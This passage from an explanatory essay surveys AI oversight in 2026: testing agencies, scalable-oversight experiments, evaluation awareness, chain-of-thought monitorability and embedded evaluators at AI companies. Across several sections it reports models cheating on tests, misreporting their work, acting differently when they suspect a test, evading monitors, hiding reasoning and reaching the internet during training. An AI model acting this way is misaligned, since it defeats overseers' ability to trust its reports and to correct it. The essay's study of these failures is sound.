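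They find Anthropic's arrangements lacking by these standards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold the company to its mission, and directors appointed by the trust now have a majority on the board. But the trust's governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one year at a time, and shareholders can override the trust in ways that outsiders don't fully understand. Anthropic has also published a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, says it is about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos add that nobody can enforce it.

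Suzanne Nossel, also a member of the Oversight Board, returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026). The title alludes to Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without steering his ship towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to pull the ropes tighter if he begged to be let go. An AI company would similarly have to give up some of its power before being tempted to misuse it.

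Meta's commitment to its Oversight Board was fairly limited. It agreed to obey rulings about individual posts, which have almost no effect on its business, and it can usually restore a post that it shouldn't have removed. A binding ruling against releasing a new frontier model might cost a company billions of dollars and make it lose its lead over rivals, so it would have a much stronger reason to look for a way out. The overseers would also have to rule before release, when they couldn't point to anyone the model had harmed. Legislation would make the commitment harder to escape, but it would also give politicians some control over the arrangement, and politicians have already renamed and redirected CAISI.

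## Whether checking keeps up as systems grow more capable

An oversight body that can stop a release still has to know when to do so. The theory of debate offers some hope that a weak judge could tell, but it assumes competent debaters and a judge who can reliably settle the last step of the debate. Experiments with real models and people show how well checking works without those assumptions, and can also show whether it gets better or worse as models improve. The direction isn't obvious in advance, because overseers can use better models too.

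### Rating overseers like chess players

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. The same formula works for an overseer with rating G and a system with rating H that is trying to fool it. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

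Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play games against each other, and rated each model separately on overseeing and deceiving. They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

Greater general ability doesn't always give an advantage at a particular task. Two toddlers are equally bad at chess even if one is cleverer, and two adults who have mastered noughts and crosses will always draw. Engels and colleagues tested this idea on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can bring the total to 1, then 6, 11, 16 and 21, whatever the opponent does. A model that has worked this out and goes first can't be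 beaten, even by a superintelligence. Ideally, every oversight task would be like this, and checking a formal proof in Lean comes close.

The four games used to study oversight are less tidy. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is the killer. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third judges. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a working program, and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third, the narrator, decides what happens.

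In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped overseers more than deceivers. In Backdoor Code it helped deceivers more, because stronger models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better. These results are better for overseers than one might expect, though the games were fairly artificial. In 12% of the Wargames transcripts, for example, the narrator invented a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate. Winning that game probably depends as much on what the narrator treats as plausible as on what would work on a real company.

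### Using each model to check the next

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which people use a weak model they trust to check a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the overseer of a still stronger model. No overseer has to check a model far more capable than itself. But every check has to work, because a deceptive model that passes becomes the next overseer.

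Splitting oversight into steps doesn't always help, as a toy example shows. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill at both overseeing and deceiving, and the overseer starts 400 points behind the model it must check. If it checks that model directly, it succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, it first checks a model 200 points above it, and that model then checks the final one. Each step succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time (0.24²).

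Now suppose that the task favours the overseer, as if it had 400 extra points. In a single step the two sides are level, and the overseer wins 50% of the time. With two steps, each overseer is effectively 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time, so the whole chain works 58% of the time. With four steps, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but the whole chain works only 52% of the time.

| Steps | No advantage for the overseer | 400-point advantage for the overseer |
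|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

So nesting helps only when checking is easier than deceiving by a large enough margin. Without an advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win even the smallest step, and adding steps gives it more chances to lose. Even with a slight advantage of 100 points, the overseer wins less often with two steps (13%) than with one (15%).

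Engels and colleagues then estimated how often nested oversight would succeed in their four games if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is only slightly above chance, since a judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win. Success rates generally fall as the gap widens.

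These numbers are extrapolated from ratings in single games. Nobody ran the full chains, so the numbers don't describe a real safety system, though they would be alarming if they did. The deceptive models were ordinary models asked to deceive, and they may be less skilled at it than models trained to deceive. The calculation also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, but in practice one deceptive model could deliberately approve another.

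Even a much higher success rate might not be enough, because overseers would have to succeed again with each new system. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long control would last if a single failure lost it permanently. If overseers had a 99% chance of success each time and faced a new test every month, they would have even odds of keeping control for about 69 months, or less than six years. With a test every year, they would have the same odds of keeping it for about 69 years. Companies could therefore help as much by handing control to stronger systems less often as by improving their checks.

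### People and models as judges

Some early results on debate were encouraging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) reported that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge hears from a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. In consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), stronger advisers made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often. Having an opponent therefore seems to protect the judge from someone arguing persuasively for the wrong answer.

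Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, replaced the human judges with weak language models and tried many more kinds of question. They added a version of consultancy in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it believes. Recchia and colleagues point out that this simple arrangement was hard to beat reliably. If a model is usually right and usually honest, a judge will do quite well by believing it, which leaves a clever protocol little room to improve.

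In these experiments, the debaters could often read a passage that the judge couldn't. The judge might have understood the passage if allowed to read it, whereas an overseer of a superintelligence might not understand the relevant information even with full access to it.

Recchia and colleagues tested the more realistic situation in which people know that a model is mostly right. They gave 192 people recruited online two-choice questions that were hard for non-specialists. A version of GPT-4, which people could consult, got 75% of these questions right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's longer answers by doing research online, and some got a research plan from the model. People with and without a plan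 became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

An earlier experiment had seemed more hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. Some participants said they had cross-examined it. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, though hard questions may also have led to longer conversations. They suspect that many people relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, which is becoming less common.

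As a model improves, it gets harder for an overseer to add anything. Suppose a model answers 9,900 out of 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. An overseer catches half of its mistakes but also wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. She fixes 50 answers and spoils 198, which raises the number of mistakes from 100 to 248. Her oversight does harm if all mistakes are equally bad, but it may be well worth having if some of the 50 she fixed were attempts at sabotage. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight, though it is the one that most of these experiments report.

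Overseers may have to judge work that has no answer key. AI companies hope to use models for safety research, where someone has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE*, from August 2026, tests whether models can make that decision. Ten safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was much better. Other researchers agreed with that choice about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing could explain every other model's score.

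The 60% score may overstate Fable 5's ability. On 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60% too. There is some reason to think Fable 5 did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to think for longer, and by a similar amount on a harder version of the test. None of the other models tested this way improved on both versions.

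The models made some mistakes that better instructions might fix. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

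The human score has problems too. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The 77% applies only to pairs that someone found easy. So if a model disagrees with the experts on an ordinary pair of proposals, it isn't clear who is wrong. An AI safety researcher far better than any human would also disagree with the experts quite often, and would get a lower TASTE score as a result.

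### Recognising a test

An overseer with good judgment still needs honest evidence, which is harder to get as models become more aware of when they are being tested. Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 included an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model's awareness of a test seemed to influence a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for barely reporting what the influence was. A model might behave better because it thinks it is being tested, or act recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, and an overseer would want to correct for these in opposite ways.

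Testers can measure the effect directly by telling a model that it is being tested and seeing what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of this kind on another new Anthropic model. In one test environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, testing Fable 5.2 in an obvious benchmark would underestimate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

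peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. Fable 5.2's accounts of its work seemed so honest that the automatic grader looked broken when it marked them as cheating. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported some of the numbers in it.

Tests and real use still look quite different to models. In an OpenAI study from November 2026, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, this happened in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures count only the suspicions that models wrote down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that OpenAI also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and expects future versions to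 assume that they are always in a test. That might even help, if a model that always suspects a test always behaves well. But a model that could reliably tell tests from real use could behave well in tests and badly in real use.

More realistic tests would help, but models also outgrow tests quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building its hardest simulation of a cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and AISI said the simulation "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

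### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, reported that monitoring this text can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only what a model does and says. It also warned that this advantage might be fragile. A few months later, OpenAI tested whether models could control what they wrote in their reasoning, found that they mostly couldn't, and called this "good news".

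Newer models are better at changing their reasoning when instructed to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures are for reasoning of about a thousand words or slightly less. A model that can change its reasoning on request could presumably also change it for its own purposes.

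Models also need less written working to solve hard problems. In December 2026, AISI published tests of the mathematics models could do without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can do this much mathematics without written working may also be able to do a lot of planning that overseers can't read.

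AISI also tested monitors in simulations where testers told models to escape a restricted environment while another AI watched their actions. Recent models sometimes evaded the monitor, and did so more often than earlier ones, but it still caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. Models also struggled to keep things out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to misbehave, these tests show what models can do but give little evidence of how often they would try.

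AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that overseers rely on are weakening. AISI staff had forecast this in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), based partly on interviews with 25 experts. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the decline had come "faster than we anticipated".

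AI models are becoming harder to monitor partly because they are becoming more capable. OpenAI researchers studied models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps in detail, according to Инк, a Russian business magazine. Companies are unlikely to make their models less capable on purpose, but the researchers also point to choices that companies could make differently, including a model's architecture, its training and how much they try to save on computing. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model that writes out a lot of its reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run.

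Astra's architecture is an example of such a choice. OpenAI used a looped Transformer, which can run the same layers several times and so do more computation for each word it writes. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If only one company kept its models' reasoning readable, it would have to pay more to run them than its competitors pay to run theirs.

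A model's written reasoning doesn't fully record how it reached its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, as Exame recounts, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning can even mislead a monitor. In a recent AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why, or said how many records this covered. Perhaps excuses in the reasoning swayed the monitor, as they sway people. AISI also suspects that models from the same family share blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations independently, only 1% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 10%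 do.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59% of the time. An overseer could therefore lose a lot of protection even if no single condition looked very weak.

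OpenAI found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better, but a monitor that missed more of its misbehaviour could produce the same result. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and monitoring catches 80% of the first model's misbehaviour but only 40% of the second's, the second will trigger half as many warnings. A low number of warnings is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour when the overseer can see less of what a model does.

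More capable models don't always behave worse. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each. All five cheated, but the stronger models didn't cheat more than the weaker ones. AISI thinks cheating depends more on how developers train the models than on how capable they are, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Some wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated, and others reasoned about whether it was cheating and then did it anyway.

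### AI tools that help the overseer

The obvious way to keep up is to give overseers better AI too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to tricks that get a model to break its rules. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and looked at the scores. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

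It worked for all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of about six hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't help. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

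The comparison is a bit unfair, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The humans had to submit one idea without seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have inflated it. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and another AI had to catch them. For example, some resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

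The experiment was possible because people had already built tests for deception and the other faults. The agents didn't have to decide what deception was or whether it mattered, only how to get a better score. In TASTE, by contrast, there was no score to improve, and most models did no better than guessing. A score can also mislead, because it would rise just as much if training taught a model to recognise tests of deception and be honest only in those. The unseen test and the larger audits make this less likely for the small models in the experiment, but they would offer weaker protection with a model as test-aware as Mythos 5.2.

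Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, try to make use of overseers that are each rather weak. At every step, a capable agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person. Several overseers, which could be smaller models or simple rules, then score the actions too. The further their scores for an action are from their scores for the fallback, the larger its penalty. The system picks the action with the highest value of

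usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ (lambda) sets how cautious it is.

Suppose an agent wants to rewrite part of a payment system and scores the rewrite at 10. The fallback scores 2, and the overseers' penalties for the rewrite add up to 4. If the penalty's weight, λ, is 1, the rewrite gets 10 − 4 = 6, which is higher than the fallback's score, so it goes ahead. If λ is 3, the rewrite gets 10 − 12 = −2, and the system uses the fallback. The overseers only have to notice that the rewrite is unusual, without knowing what the agent should do.

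The system adjusts λ as it learns what went wrong. If the target is harm in at most 5% of steps, λ might rise by 0.95 after every harmful action and fall by 0.05 after every safe one. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel out one harmful one, so the long-run rate of harm is at most 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that this limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. They tested the method on software tasks, with a stronger agent deliberately working against its overseers, and on text-based games that count unethical acts. The rates of harm were close to the targets.

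This is a rare guarantee about weak overseers and a strong system, but it requires that somebody notice each harm soon after it happens and that a safe fallback exist. If the agent hides a flaw that nobody finds for a year, λ keeps falling throughout that year. If every overseer gives a dangerous action the same score as the fallback, the penalty is zero and no amount of caution will stop the action. The guarantee is also about an average, so it would suit a system that makes many small mistakes but not one that could cause catastrophes, for which a 5% rate isn't a useful target.

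Companies already use AI monitors. OpenAI's system looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity, has other models review its reasoning and actions, and alerts a person if something seems wrong. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also ran the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alarm at a point more than 30 hours before the agents broke in. This is OpenAI's own account, and it is easier to catch an incident after studying it. Still, no human team could read that much activity, so AI has extended what overseers can see, at least when the model isn't trying very hard to hide.

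### What would settle the question

Nobody can test an overseer against a superintelligence before one exists, but researchers could measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. Engels and colleagues want to try their method in more realistic settings, such as the ones developers use to train and contain models. A convincing experiment would test the same team of people, using the best AI tools they trust, against each new generation of models for several years. Developers would train some of those models to deceive, because prompting alone may not make a model deceive well. The experimenters would need to know the right answers when the overseers didn't, and to include tasks whose results can't be checked exactly, such as safety research. They would also need to show that the models behaved the same whether or not they thought they were being tested.

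If the team caught about as many deceptions from each new generation of systems as from the last, and the experimenters had predicted this, there would be much better evidence than there is now that weak overseers can check strong systems. If the team caught fewer each time, even with better tools, relying on checking beyond the range they had tested would be reckless. Developers would then need limits that hold regardless of the system's reasoning, or they would have to stop building more capable systems.

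An experiment to show that an overseer rarely fails would have to be large. Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames for each pair of models, and an overseer that won all 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries would take about 3,000 wins in a row, and every new generation of models would require another test of that size.

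## Whether overseers have the people, access and independence they need

Somebody has to pay for tests that large and persuade AI companies to provide the models for testing. In 2026 the British government was better placed to do this than the American one, even though most of the leading companies are American.

### The British and American testers

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science and technology department, says its budget is £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. A column in Mint calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models and says many of its staff took a pay cut to join.

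Sources disagree about how much CAISI has to spend. The Mint column says $10 million a year, while IFP and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* say about $15 million. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026. The higher figure includes the half of the loan that belongs to 2026. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what CAISI can count on, because the loan runs out. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

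Even on the higher figure, AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI, and more than three times as many staff. The US government is also much bigger than the British one. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to testing AI as Britain does.

Neither body has much legal power. Companies volunteer their models for testing, and neither body can stop a release. The two began as close partners. In 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the AI Security Institute.

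By 2026 their results looked quite different. Companies release each major model with a system card that describes how it did in tests. Transformer points out that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is imperfect because companies choose what goes into a card and CAISI may have reported some findings privately. But AISI has also published results that are unflattering to the companies, including that all five leading models in one study cheated on its cybersecurity tests.

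AISI has good connections too. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so a worrying result can reach the prime minister through someone who understands it. Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. An agency that refused to hire from AI companies would struggle to find people who know how frontier models work, but hiring from them means that staff will often be checking the work of former colleagues.

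### How Washington sidelined CAISI

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a well-respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

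CAISI's staff kept testing. They seem to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government forced it offline that month, and CAISI's new head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, formally made the decision. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between people close to the president, in which CAISI's tests had little influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the department to help restore access. CAISI also had only a small part in the decision to delay GPT-5.6.

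A government might reasonably hesitate to put a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models, and test results can contain secrets. But the administration stopped the assessments in general, so Congress and the public can no longer tell whether officials followed CAISI's advice or even received any. The administration could do all this without Congress because no law sets out CAISI's responsibilities. Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in new voluntary standards, so it may regain some influence.

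CAISI's troubles came from politicians, and had little to do with AI companies paying it or withholding information.

### Europe has the legal power

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

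The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation. This gives people outside the Commission a way to start an investigation, which neither AISI nor CAISI offers.

The Office may have more trouble finding people to use these powers. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the Office also has to promote AI in Europe. It gets technical assistance from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Anthropic and OpenAI have also chosen to evaluate them. The Office and two of the companies it regulates turn to the same organisation because so few people have this expertise.

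### METR's desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started with a team from METR.

Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. The six can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

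The evaluators also can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The first two have little to do with whether a model is safe, but architecture can matter a lot. An evaluator who didn't know about the looped design of OpenAI's Astra, for example, might trust its written reasoning too much. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, but Anthropic decides when they do.

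METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was redacted.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR is at the highest. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Starting a new partner on something small makes sense, but it also means that SecureBio is reviewing the company that will make that decision.

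METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. It doesn't seem to need their money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than four times CAISI's yearly budget. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will also work inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially, so Accenture's fee is awkward by the company's own standard.

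The terms might have been worse. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Within a few days Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic disputes that this account describes all its discussions, and OpenAI says it never sought to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had by then signed a letter demanding independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, which may have helped improve the terms.

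### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own question to answer.

Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, though it will publish some of what it learns.

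These are useful questions, but all four organisations have much less freedom than an employee. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, partly to check for conflicts of interest. Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says conversations with employees help evaluators learn what they are missing. An employee who thinks managers are hiding something is unlikely to wait for their approval before speaking.

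Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This might prevent Apollo from publishing something it misunderstood in a casual conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI can ask for redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which is a serious restriction because the public has no other way to learn about them. The full report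 will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

OpenAI can delay findings as well as redact them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole, but less so for a finding that a model tends to deceive people, because nobody knows how long that would take to fix.

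Critics think Altman has broken his promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the firings may make other employees more careful around assessors. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027.

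### What access bought

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, so its reviews are the best evidence of what outsiders can learn with good access. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report, so at least one review seems to have changed what a company told the public.

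On 20 October METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's work, its claim that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do so much harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability probably won't keep the risk low for long, and it doesn't show how models would behave if they could cause catastrophic harm.

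METR had also seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The next two publications, on 5 November, were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, so the public statement was only narrowly true on that measure. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

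In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy seemed to have been crossed already.

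The longer study behind this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It began before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from their work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

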